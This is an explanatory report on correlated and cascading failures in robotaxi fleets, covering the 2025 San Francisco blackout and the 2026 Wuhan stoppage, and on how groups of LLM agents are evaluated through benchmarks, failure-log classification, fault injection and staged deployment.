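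Isolation limits how far errors spread. In the network example with k = 3 and q = 0.5, letting each agent pass an unconfirmed report to only one other agent reduces kq from 1.5 to 0.5, so false reports die out. True reports also die out if agents are no more likely to accept them than false ones. A better rule would restrict only unconfirmed reports and let agents send confirmed ones to everyone, although a real flood that only one drone can see might then stay unconfirmed for a long time. For such cases, each agent could record where it sends a report, so that if the report proves false, a correction can follow the same path instead of depending on chance to reach every agent that was misled.

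Power and communication networks can limit the damage with backup batteries and local controls, but these only buy time and don't remove the dependence. A phone mast with a four-hour battery keeps working through a short blackout. In a longer one, a crew has to bring a generator before the battery runs out, possibly through streets where the traffic lights aren't working.

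## Why a whole robotaxi fleet can fail at once

A fleet of robotaxis can stop because all the cars share a weakness and meet the same problem at the same time. This is called a correlated failure, and it differs from a cascade, in which one failure causes the next.

Suppose ten driverless cars have stopped in one street. If the first broke down and blocked the other nine, the stoppage is a cascade, and towing the first car frees the rest. If all ten stopped because they lost contact with the same server, towing one car doesn't free the others. A remedy for one kind of failure may therefore not work for the other. For example, leaving enough room for cars to turn round limits a cascade but doesn't restore contact with the server.

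### What the cars in a fleet share

Cars in one fleet usually run the same software, so they tend to make the same choice when they see the same thing. Human drivers at a junction with dead traffic lights rarely all make the same mistake, because one edges forward, another waits and a third takes another road.

Anthropic's experiments show how alike LLM agents can act. In one, 18 of 30 agents chose the same name for their branch of a software project. Those 18 ran on the same model and had started at the same time. In another experiment, Anthropic asked each agent in a swarm to create something impressive, and more than half built either a program that simulates rays of light or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could have warned one another. According to Anthropic, agents differ only in their model, the software around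 it and the information they have received, so agents that match in all three act alike. It expects more variety in real use, where agents will have different backgrounds.

Applying this to cars is an inference, since driving programs differ from chatbots and no two cars see exactly the same street. But if one car handles a situation badly, every car with the same software may handle it badly too, which isn't true of human drivers.

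The cars in a fleet also share phone networks, company servers, charging depots and remote staff. In unclear situations, a Waymo car can request advice from a remote assistant, who doesn't steer it. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that about half of the assistants work in the Philippines and that the American half includes a team that handles collisions and towing.

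One assistant for every 43 cars can be enough if the cars need help at different times. Suppose all 3,000 cars are driving and each needs one minute of help an hour. That keeps 50 of the roughly 70 assistants busy. If a power cut raises the need to four minutes an hour for a quarter of the fleet, the cars need about 88 assistants, so requests pile up and delay one another. If the assistants serve all cities from one pool, a power cut in San Francisco then also makes cars in Phoenix wait longer.

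### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco lost power, and officials blamed a fire at a substation, Fortune reported. Many traffic lights went dark. Most of the timeline comes from two filings to the state's utilities regulator: one from Waymo (2026), and SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), also filed on behalf of the city's police, fire and emergency departments.

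| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Noon | The first traffic lights go dark |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation, where a Waymo car is blocking traffic |
| About 3 pm | Waymo begins recalling some cars because its own facilities are losing power |
| About 5 pm | Requests for help rise far above the usual number |
| 5:14 pm | The city sends out an ambulance, which a stopped Waymo delays by 40 minutes |
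| 5:43 pm | A dispatcher calls Waymo about a car blocking a fire crew, and is still on hold ten minutes later |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6–8 pm | Reports to the city about driverless cars reach their peak |

Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Sometimes a car also asks a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for an answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a statement from the days after the blackout, describes these checks as a precaution from the fleet's early days that had worked in smaller outages. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But the outage caused a spike in confirmation requests and then a backlog, and some cars stood at junctions waiting for answers.

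Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They recorded 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, by the regulator's definition, the car could not proceed without help. SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, the county transportation authority's account of a later hearing, mistakenly describes these as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, when they were stops, averaging about two per car. The count may also overstate the trouble at dark signals, because it may include cars in ordinary congestion or behind another stationary vehicle. More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in at least 63 cases.

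Soon after the blackout, several experts suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*. Waymo later blamed the volume of requests. Its explanation is more plausible for most of the stops, since so many requests could not have reached the assistants without a working connection. Patchy coverage may still have held up some cars.

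The cars also got in one another's way. One resident told Fortune that five Waymos were crowding the junction outside his apartment, and a quarter of the incidents reported to the city involved more than one driverless car. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith saw the same pattern in images from that day. He points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that helpers may have to free some cars before others can move. For example, if three cars are waiting in a single lane, answering the third car's request first achieves nothing. He speculates that the industry manages such queues badly and treats each car as independent.

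The robotaxi failure during the blackout therefore began as a correlated one, with many cars following the same rule at dark traffic signals. It then became partly a cascade, as waiting cars lengthened the queue for help and blocked the road.

In its statement, Waymo linked the suspension to the city's advice to stay off the streets. But Mayor Daniel Lurie said that he had called Waymo's chief executive after hearing about blocked emergency vehicles, and that the company then complied with his request to remove the cars. Suspending rides could not clear the streets at once, because the cars still had to find somewhere to park or drive to a depot. The depots may also have been harder to use, since the power cut had reached Waymo's facilities.

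Waymo has since changed its software and how it manages the fleet. Staff can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces confirmation requests. A sudden rise in requests about dead signals also triggers an alert, so staff can step in sooner.

### What the city found

San Francisco identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymo cars blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was 41 minutes late. SFMTA thinks these figures are too low, because staff put their normal duties ahead of paperwork. It also acknowledges that it often can't tell from the city's records which effects came from the cars and which from the power cut.

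Waymo's phone line for emergency services also had too few staff to handle demand, and this took up dispatchers' time. Dispatchers called the line 31 times between about 3 and 8 pm and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold. One dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line. The blackout had also made dispatchers busier, with 3,978 emergency calls that day against an average of 2,785.

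During an earlier emergency, on 8 June 2025, dispatchers had already made five calls to the same line, lasting 38 minutes in total, without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text message from the mayor.

Waymo and the city still disagree about some details. Waymo told the regulator it knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved by hand, while the city counted at least four incidents. Waymo also reported no notable problems at dark signals in the first hours. Firefighters had to move one of its cars at the substation soon after 2:20 pm, but that car may have stopped for a reason other than a dark signal.

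At a regulator's conference in January, a Waymo representative conceded that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). At a city hearing in March, the company apologised and said it had given its emergency hotline staff more training and begun to sort problems by urgency. But SFCTA reports that Waymo's representatives would not disclose how long the disabled cars had blocked traffic or how many cars there were per remote operator. The worldwide figures from February don't show how many assistants were available to San Francisco during the blackout.

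### How a queue outlasts its cause

A simple model with invented numbers shows why a short surge can cause a long disruption. Suppose a fleet's helpers can clear 10 requests a minute. When the lights go out, 30 requests a minute arrive for half an hour. The backlog grows by 20 a minute and reaches 600. After the surge, 4 requests a minute still arrive, so the backlog shrinks by only 6 a minute and takes another 100 minutes to clear.

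If the helpers answer requests in the order they arrive, a car that asks at the end of the surge waits an hour. The average wait over the 130 minutes is 30 minutes, even though the helpers take no longer than usual to answer each request.

Small changes to these numbers have large effects:

| Change | Largest backlog | Time to clear it after the surge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 100 minutes |
| Twice as many helpers | 300 | 19 minutes |
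| The company ends the surge after 10 minutes | 200 | 33 minutes |
| The cars ask a third as often during the surge | 0 | 0 minutes |

The last two rows correspond to Waymo's alerts and its blackout marker. Having the cars ask for help less often is the easiest fix in the model, but it removes a safety check, so it makes sense only if the cars are good enough at judging dark junctions alone. The 7,000 crossings suggest that they usually are, though Waymo's published figures don't show how many of those crossings relied on a helper's answer.

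The model leaves out that waiting cars can block others. Suppose every 100 waiting cars cause one extra request a minute. The backlog then reaches about 700 by the end of the surge instead of 600. After the surge, 11 requests arrive each minute (the usual 4 plus 7 caused by waiting cars), but the helpers can clear only 10, so the queue keeps growing.

A real fleet would eventually run out of cars that could request help. A backlog of 600 would already include most of the 829 cars that were in the blackout area at some point. The model can't be fitted to that evening because Waymo's filing doesn't give the number of requests. But reports to the city peaked late, after Waymo had suspended rides, as one would expect if the queue outlasted its cause.

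The order in which helpers handle the waiting cars also matters. If 60 of the 600 cars are blocking routes that ambulances need, helpers who start with those can free them in six minutes. If helpers take the cars in order of arrival, some of those 60 could wait up to an hour. To prioritise them, the company has to know which streets the ambulances need, and the city has that information.

Where a car waits also matters. If all 600 cars had pulled over before asking for help, the delay would mainly have affected their passengers. Smith argues that a car that pauses in an active lane, as a human driver would not, arguably shouldn't count as "level 4", the industry's label for cars that can reach a safe state without human help. But a car at the front of a queue at a dark junction may have no kerb within reach, so it would have to decide to pull over before it got there.

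### The stoppage in Wuhan

The clearest case of a correlated failure comes from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese company Baidu. *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (Caixin Global, 2026) reports that its cars began stopping in the middle of roads in Wuhan at 8:57 pm on 31 March 2026. Police attributed the stoppage to a "system failure" and reported no injuries, though there were minor collisions. Reuters (2026) reported that a traffic officer put the number of affected cars at 100 or more. Baidu had more than 1,000 robotaxis in the city, but it is unclear how many were on the road that evening.

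The cause is less certain. 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese commentary written 100 days after the cars stopped, states that they lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a rule to stop where they were. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) supports this with a quote from a rider who heard about a network fault from customer service. But the same article reports that Baidu had still not published the cause or the details of its fixes by September, so lost contact is a likely but unconfirmed explanation.

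If this explanation is right, the cars could have stopped without affecting one another. They stopped on several of Wuhan's main roads, including two of its ring roads, and removing any one of them would not have restarted the rest. More remote helpers might not have freed the cars either, if their advice had to travel over the broken connection. To handle such a failure, cars need to be able to leave the road safely by themselves, which a draft Chinese standard would require.

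The passengers did depend on a shared pool of support staff. The rider in FintecDaily's article pressed an emergency button, reached customer service within seconds and got out. Another passenger called more than 20 times before anyone answered, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), and one spent almost two hours on an elevated road.

The day after the cars stopped, Baidu suspended the whole Wuhan service. It resumed the service only in August, in a few outer districts. China also withheld robotaxi authorisations for several months, according to San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026).

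### Three later incidents in California

Waymo's cars had more trouble in California in 2026, but a group of stopped robotaxis is not always a sign that they interacted.

| Incident | What the cars had in common | Did they affect one another? |
|---|---|---|
| Fireworks, July | The same traffic jam and limited batteries | Probably, as part of the jam |
| Flooding, November | Difficulty with flooded streets | No sign of it |
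| Motorway closure, November | Difficulty recognising construction zones | Unclear |

After the Fourth of July fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge, dozens of Waymo cars stalled in gridlock in San Francisco. Several ran out of charge and crews had to tow them, according to *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026). The stalled cars probably made the problem worse for each other, because a car without power blocks the traffic behind it, and cars stuck in the same jam drain their batteries at the same time. But the crowds would have caused a jam without any robotaxis, and the reports don't show how much the robotaxis added to it. At least two other Waymo cars drove over lit fireworks, and one caught fire, but these cars made the same mistake because they shared a weakness, not because one affected the other.

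The robotaxi failures during the flooding on 18 November seem to have come only from a weakness the cars shared. Individual cars stopped in front of water in different parts of San Francisco. On Oak Street, a stopped car blocked one of the few passable lanes, and other drivers had to go through deeper water to get round it. These details come from local reports collected in Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026). One passenger waited half an hour while three specialists tried to move her car. Her delay came from their failed attempts rather than a queue for help, so extra staff might not have shortened it.

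Waymo had reduced its fleet before the storm and paused the service at about 11 am, according to *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026) in The Machine Record, a register of robot incidents. Some cars were already stuck by the time of the pause. Before the next storm, the company stopped all Bay Area rides from 4 am on 23 November, as ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports.

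The motorway incident is harder to classify. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The second and third may have followed the first, or all three may have misread the same cones. A shared weakness is the safer conclusion, because Waymo had told federal regulators in June about more than a dozen entries into closed motorway work zones, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. On 6 November, a single Waymo car tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

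California's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's driverless motorway service an "imminent hazard" and barred it on 11 November, according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026). Waymo described the episodes as largely isolated. Because the cars share software, however, even an isolated mistake is a reason to check every car. Waymo paused motorway rides in all its markets, including Phoenix and Miami, where California has no authority. The pause was also a fleet-wide stop, but it was planned and left no cars standing in traffic lanes.

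### Safer cars and a badly managed fleet

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in self-driving car safety, called Waymo's handling of the blackout an "operational management failure". He told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. In his view, Waymo couldn't deal with so many cars needing help at once and should have suspended service as soon as the trouble started. He also asked what would have happened in an earthquake, with thousands of robotaxis blocking the road.

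Waymo's filing largely supports Koopman. The company suspended rides almost an hour after requests began to surge, and it has since added an alert that would prompt it to act sooner. But the rule that made cars wait for confirmation was part of the system's design, and Waymo changed that rule too, so the software and management problems are harder to separate than Koopman's remark implies.

If many households come to rely on robotaxis, suspending the service early, before a flood or fire, leaves some of them without a way out. Smith and his co-author Matthew Wansley have called for emergency plans that account for this dependence.

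Waymo calculates that its driverless cars are involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than cars with human drivers, according to Potter. Over a distance in which human drivers would have 100 injury crashes, side effects such as delayed ambulances would have to cause as much harm as 82 injury crashes to cancel out that benefit. An ordinary power cut is very unlikely to cause that much harm, but a blocked evacuation route after a major earthquake might.

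Both readings can be right, because the crash rate counts injuries in collisions and the blackout showed a different kind of failure. A car standing still in front of an ambulance adds no crashes or miles, so the rate stays the same even if the car blocks the road for 40 minutes.

Counting stops per mile would not show whether cars get stuck separately or all together. Suppose two fleets have 1,000 cars each, and every car is stuck for one hour in every 1,000. In the first fleet, the cars get stuck independently, so on average one is stuck at any moment, and more than six are stuck at once for less than one hour in 10,000. In the second fleet, all 1,000 cars get stuck together for one hour about every six weeks. Both fleets have the same rate per mile, but traffic can get round one stopped car much more easily than round 1,000.

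High mileage also provides little evidence about rare events. Hundreds of cars driving through one blackout collect thousands of miles of data, but the data cover only one blackout, so the cars' results are not independent trials.

A better measure would record how many cars are stuck at once, for how long, and how close they are to fire stations, hospitals and evacuation routes. Waymo already reports detailed stoppage data to the state regulator but claims that the data is confidential, and after the blackout it released only the totals. San Francisco has asked the regulator to reject such claims so that the city can see, before the next emergency, where cars tend to get stuck. Waymo argues in its filing that the totals can mislead, because only an expert review of each stop can show whether the car needed help. The city has offered to do that review with Waymo.

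## How groups of agents are tested in simulation

Cutting a city's power to test whether robotaxis block junctions would be too disruptive, so most tests of groups of agents take place in simulators. The usual measure is the success rate, the share of runs in which the group finishes its job. This leaves out much of what matters in an emergency. For example, if a team of drones delivers every medical kit in every simulated earthquake, its success rate is 100% even if half the drones did nothing useful.

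### What a group test should measure

Researchers can usefully compare a group's performance with that of a central planner that has all the information. If the planner could deliver every kit in 40 minutes and the drones need 50, the loss is 25%. In the flooded town, the ambulances that announced their choices needed 21 minutes of driving when 20 were possible, a loss of 5%. For harder jobs, nobody may know the best plan, so researchers often compare the group with a single agent that has all the information, much as MAMUBench compares teams with one shared agent.

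Testing several group sizes shows whether extra agents help. If four drones take 60 minutes, eight should ideally take 30. If eight take 40, the doubled team is only 1.5 times as fast. This comparison requires the same map and number of kits for both teams, which was not the case in CREW-Wildfire.

Developers tend to test an agent with copies of itself, so tests should also pair agents from different developers. Five developers with one agent each give ten mixed pairs. If agents deliver 90% of aid kits when working with copies of themselves and an average of 60% in mixed pairs, the loss from mixing is 30 percentage points. Each pair's result matters too, because a 60% average could include a pair that delivers nothing.

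Measuring recovery after a shock requires both the recovery time and the output lost. Suppose two teams each deliver 12 kits an hour until a relay drone crashes. Team A stops for 30 minutes and then returns to normal, while team B slows to 10 kits an hour for two hours. Team A recovers four times as fast, but it delivers six fewer kits than planned and team B delivers only four fewer, so a test that reported only recovery time would favour the team that lost more deliveries.

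Averages can also hide rare but serious failures. If one dispatch system always takes 10 minutes, and another takes 8 minutes in 95% of emergencies and 48 minutes in the rest, both average 10 minutes. Averaging only the worst 5% of cases gives 10 minutes for the first system and 48 for the second. Estimating this second kind of average takes many runs, because only five of every 100 runs count towards it.

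### The cost of working in pairs

In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much language models' scores drop when they have to share information. They split each of 32 puzzles into two partial views, neither of which was enough to solve it. Two copies of a model received one view each and exchanged messages. The collaboration tax is the score of one copy with the whole puzzle minus the score of the pair.

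A pair could score badly because the views are hard to combine or because the agents communicate poorly. To separate these causes, the researchers also gave both partial views to a single copy of the model. The table shows average scores for 11 models, where 1 is perfect.

| Type of puzzle | One copy, whole puzzle | One copy, both partial views | Two copies, one view each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial, such as finding a route | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
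| Relational, such as family trees | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Constraints, such as scheduling | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.74 |

Combining the views lowered scores slightly, and communicating lowered them about four to six times as much. Overall, pairs scored 28% lower than a single copy. The gap was about 50% for the weakest models and shrank as models became more capable. On the constraint puzzles, pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and pairs of DeepSeek V4 Pro did better than a single copy.

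In failed conversations, agents often stated things that neither agent's view supported, didn't ask for missing facts, didn't combine their views before answering, or accepted an answer without checking it. In one street-map puzzle, a Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent swapped rows and columns when it listed its walls. Its partner corrected some coordinates but never questioned the walls, so the route they agreed on relied on walls that didn't exist. Two rescue agents that used different map coordinates could make the same mistake.

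Adding instructions against these four habits recovered about 38% of the loss, give or take 14 percentage points. The true figure may be lower, because the paper's main analysis found an average gain of 0.079 points, but its check on conversation length found a gain of only 0.037 across 31 puzzles.

The study also offers some evidence about unfamiliar partners. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.87, and two copies of the much weaker GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.35. A pair with one of each averaged 0.73, closer to the stronger pair's score. But Sun and colleagues tested only three such combinations and no group larger than two, so the results don't show how the tax changes as a group grows.

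### A surge of tourists in a simulated town

Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) tested a much larger group in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* They placed 100 LLM agents in a model of a tourist district in Pokhara, Nepal. The agents worked, shopped and ran businesses, and the software tracked every rupee.

When tourists arrived 12 times as often, business revenue rose 4.62-fold. About 1.5 times as many businesses made sales, and each earned about three times as much. But total wages rose by only 3%, which could easily be due to chance. Owners changed only about 0.3% of prices. They were able to change more, but used the pricing tool only about 18 times in a run of some 28,000 actions. The researchers did not test whether a reminder would have been enough to get owners to change more prices.

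The figures compare separate runs with steadily low and steadily high arrivals, although the paper calls this a demand shock. The researchers also simulated a temporary surge but report no recovery time. The experiment therefore shows that the town adjusted poorly to higher demand, but not how quickly it would recover from a sudden surge.

The length of the test changed another conclusion. After two simulated weeks, agents' wealth rankings had barely moved, with a correlation of 0.96 between start and finish. The correlation fell to 0.83 after 12 weeks and to 0.75 in the only 26-week run. Similarly, a one-hour flood simulation could miss a failure that begins when the phone masts' batteries run out after four hours.

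A high overall success rate can also hide a breakdown in communication. The agents' economic actions succeeded about 96% of the time, but their invitations to talk failed 94–97% of the time, mostly because the software limited how many conversations an agent could have. The agents kept sending invitations despite receiving thousands of error messages explaining the limit.

### Reading the logs

To find out why a group did badly, researchers read the logs of what its agents wrote and did. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) introduced MAST, the best-known scheme for classifying failures in such logs. The paper's dataset has more than 1,600 logs from seven systems. MAST sorts failures into 14 types in three categories: flaws in the system's design (such as repeating a finished step), misalignment between agents (such as failing to ask for clarification), and poor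 checking of results (such as approving incorrect work).

People can disagree about which label fits a log. Cohen's kappa measures their agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of labels two people agree on, and pₑ is the share they would agree on by chance. If they agree on 94% of labels and chance would give 50%, kappa is 0.88. MAST's human annotators reached the same value, but on only 15 logs. A failure type that occurs in 5% of logs would appear, on average, in fewer than one of those 15, so the figure is weak evidence that annotators agree on rare types.

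Cemri and colleagues acknowledge that MAST's list of failures is not exhaustive. The logs they studied come from coding, maths and general tasks, and no MAST category covers the loss of radio contact behind a ridge. Shekkizhar and colleagues add that the agents in these logs shared a coordinator and a workspace. Some failures between agents with different principals and private information are therefore missing from MAST, which is a serious gap for an accident that involves four agencies. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes another case that fits MAST poorly, in which forecasting agents settled on a midpoint between their estimates.

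The misalignment group is also broad. In *ToMAS*, Ishfaq and Melo (2026) examined 423 logs labelled as misalignment and set aside 258 because the problem lay between an agent and a tool that only ran the agent's code. They also reviewed 242 logs from other systems, and only 39 clearly showed an agent failing to take account of what another agent knew or intended. The number of misalignment labels is therefore a poor estimate of how often agents misunderstand one another.

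Labelling a problem in a failed run also doesn't establish that it caused the failure. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), repeated steps appeared in 71% of Gemini 3 Flash's failed runs, but also in 59% of its successful ones. Incorrect checking was much more strongly associated with failure, appearing in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones.

A small sample of logs can reveal the main kinds of failure but not the rare ones. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) developed a scheme for classifying failures from 3,211 failed runs. Samples of 50 runs were enough to find all the broad categories and 81% of the 26 specific types, but finding 99% of the types required samples of 2,000. Poor information sharing was among the last types to appear as samples grew, although it could be one of the most dangerous in a rescue.

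### Finding the step that went wrong

In *DisasterBench*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested 14 language models on 233 tasks. They gave the models descriptions of 26 disaster-response tools and asked for a plan for each task that named the tools, their inputs and the links between steps. The researchers looked for the earliest mistake in each plan, because an early mistake can make every later step look wrong.

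In one example, a chain of tools uses a rain forecast to estimate the speed of traffic on flooded roads, but a planner leaves out the step that converts the forecast into a format the flood model can read.

| Step | Correct plan | Faulty plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecast the rain | Forecast the rain |
| 2 | Convert the forecast | Predict flood depth |
| 3 | Predict flood depth | Predict traffic speed |
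| 4 | Predict traffic speed | – |

The First-Point-of-Failure procedure compares the plans from the top and stops at the first difference. At each step it checks the tool, then the inputs and outputs, then the links to earlier steps. Here it stops at the wrong tool in step 2, while a simple count would find three wrong steps. If the planner had chosen all four tools correctly but fed the unconverted forecast into the flood model, the procedure would find a wrong input at step 3.

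Across all the models and five ways of prompting them, 8,523 plans failed. The first mistake was a wrong tool in 49% of them and a wrong input or output in 36%. Most of the rest had unnecessary steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best result, with 73% of plans fully correct. It got nearly all one-step plans right but only 53–61% of four-step plans, depending on the prompting method. If errors were independent, a 97% success rate per step would give 89% for four steps, so longer plans seem to be harder for reasons beyond the number of steps.

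Some failures came from the answer format rather than poor planning. When DeepSeek V3.2 had to reason before answering, its score fell from 58% to 36%. The score rose to 62% when software enforced the format.

The first difference also isn't always a mistake, because the benchmark accepts only one plan per task. In its 32 branching tasks, a planner would fail for doing two independent steps in the opposite order. The benchmark never runs the plans, so it can't show whether an error would have delayed a rescue or had no effect.

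### Breaking things on purpose

Fault injection means deliberately breaking an agent, message or sensor during a test. Because the testers know what they broke, they don't have to infer the cause from logs. *OrchestraBench* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) injected five kinds of fault into a chain of calculations, then repeated the test with the same calculations presented as a loan application. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 still reached the right final answer. Each figure is based on 30 runs.

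| Injected fault | Calculations | Loan application |
|---|---|---|
| A tool fails | 100% | 70% |
| An instruction is ambiguous | 30% | 40% |
| Earlier information is corrupted | 0% | 0% |
| Two results conflict | 0% | 0% |
| The agent acts too early | 0% | 0% |

Retrying did not help with the last three faults, because they persisted. The agent coped with a broken tool by doing the calculation itself, but a route planner could not do the same if its flood map failed.

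When the researchers gave the agent a trusted copy of the earlier result and allowed it to make corrections, it recovered from 67% of the faults that did not involve a tool. Without the trusted copy, it recovered from 8%. This supports sending the drone's photograph along with its flood report, so that the agent receiving the report can check it against the photograph.

Chen, Gu and colleagues also measured the cascade radius, the number of later stages that an injected error corrupts. For faults that did not involve a tool, the radius grew from 0.9 in chains of three stages to 4.7 in chains of seven. Much of this growth came from the test's design, because each stage used the previous stage's result.

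In these experiments, OrchestraBench tested a single agent that worked through every stage, so no second agent could notice the error. MAS-FIRE, an earlier benchmark that Chen, Gu and colleagues describe as the closest to theirs, injects 15 kinds of fault into three multi-agent systems.

### Do traffic benchmarks test failures?

Benchmarks for traffic signals have mostly measured how well controllers perform when everything works. RESCO provides a fixed set of road networks and standard controllers for comparison, and LibSignal lets the same controller run in two different simulators. *Sim2Signal* (Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) states that neither isolates the effects of broken sensors or delayed commands. *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (2025) notes that simulations often assume stable traffic, without accidents, sensor errors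 or drivers who change route.

Some studies include failures, such as a 2019 simulation of broken sensors at a single junction. But a study of robustness may test only some of the relevant conditions. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) found 11–31% less delay than with a well-tuned conventional controller at one junction. It tested changes in traffic demand but left sensor failures and networks of junctions to future work.

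Sim2Signal, published in September 2026, fills much of this gap. It trains controllers in one simulator and tests them in another, where the researchers add noisy or broken detectors, late signal changes or bad weather, or set a different goal, such as lower emissions. Its ten road networks each have 1 to 16 signals.

Late signal changes hurt performance the most. Among the sensor problems, detectors that covered only a short stretch of road typically did the most harm and broken detectors the least. The researchers also tested 18 methods for making controllers more robust. Some reliably helped with late or restricted signal changes, but for the other problems, a method that worked on one network could fail on another. In some cases, every method made the controller worse.

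The benchmark provides little evidence about recovery, because a broken detector stays broken for the whole run. It measures failures mainly by average travel time, which can hide a single street where traffic has stopped. The main results come from one run per setting, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

### How far to trust a simulation

Simulated people can behave very differently from real ones. Households typically spend 20–50% of an unexpected payment, but when Regmi and colleagues gave 20 of their agents 5,000 rupees each, the agents spent only 3–4% of the money in the following 13 days. Replacing the language model changed every outcome the researchers measured, including median wealth, which fell by 23%. The result of a simulated evacuation could therefore depend on which model plays the residents. *SimCity* (2025), which simulates households and firms with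 LLM agents, reproduces several well-known economic patterns, but according to its ethics statement, it isn't calibrated to real data and doesn't predict reality.

Models of the physical world have gaps too. The fire model behind the crew-assignment program left out the days of fastest fire growth, and the fitted model of cruise control understated how much a line of seven cars would slow down. The "real world" in Sim2Signal is a second simulator, so the benchmark can identify fragile controllers, but passing it doesn't show that a controller will work on a street.

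Radio failures are easy to simulate unrealistically, for example by dropping messages at random. Robots can overcome random losses by resending messages, but resending doesn't help when a ridge blocks the signal. A team could therefore pass such a test easily and still fail in a mountain valley.

Many tests also use a language model to judge the logs. MAST's automated annotator reached a kappa of 0.77 against human labels when its prompt included examples, and 0.58 without them. Sun and colleagues compared their automated judge with the majority view of four experts and found kappas of 0.51 to 0.73. The experts agreed with one another no better, at 0.40 to 0.69, so part of the problem is that the categories are vague. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that different models can disagree about the specific cause of a failure even when they judge the same answers by the same definitions. It also finds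 that failed runs often end without an error message, so testers can't rely on the software to flag them.

Judges of this quality are good enough to compare common failures but not to count rare ones. Suppose 20 of 1,000 logs contain a dangerous failure, and a judge catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It flags 18 real failures and 49 false ones, so a person has to check every flag. A program is safer where it can check the result directly, as with the calculations in OrchestraBench.

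No published benchmark appears to simulate rescue teams, traffic signals and ordinary drivers together. DisasterBench links rain to traffic speed, but only 3 of its 233 tasks use the traffic tool, and it doesn't simulate moving vehicles. RoboCup Rescue has blocked roads and police who clear them, but its teams don't control traffic signals. MOASEI covers wildfires and ride-sharing, but in separate tracks.

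The gap matters because a group of agents can pass both kinds of test and still fail when a disaster disrupts traffic. Suppose a flood closes one of two roads to a hospital. The other road can carry 1,000 cars an hour and normally has 900. If 400 more cars an hour divert to it, a queue forms and grows by 300 cars an hour. An ambulance that reaches the queue after half an hour and can't get past it waits nine minutes. Neither a rescue simulator without ordinary traffic nor a signal benchmark without a flood would reproduce this delay.

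## How test results support a decision to deploy

No simulator reproduces a whole flooded city, so whoever decides whether to deploy agents must rely on incomplete evidence. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) recommend testing in stages that gradually raise the possible harm, so that failures appear while people can still contain them. They wrote for organisations that run their own teams of LLM agents, but the stages make sense for other agents too. The table applies them to a hypothetical team of 12 search drones.

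| Stage | What the drones do | What testers learn | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Search virtual valleys, some with broken radios | How errors spread and how team size matters | Whether real radios and cameras behave the same way |
| Sandbox | Fly at a closed site | Whether the team copes with real equipment | How it copes with real victims and other rescuers |
| Pilot | Join a few real searches under close supervision | How it copes with real weather, terrain and people | How it performs with less supervision |
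| Full use with monitoring | Join every search | Which rare failures the earlier stages missed | What happens in conditions that have not yet occurred |

Testers should investigate any difference between the results of two stages before moving on. If the drones cover a valley in 40 minutes in simulation but need 70 at the closed site, the simulator is wrong about something, and its other results are in doubt too.

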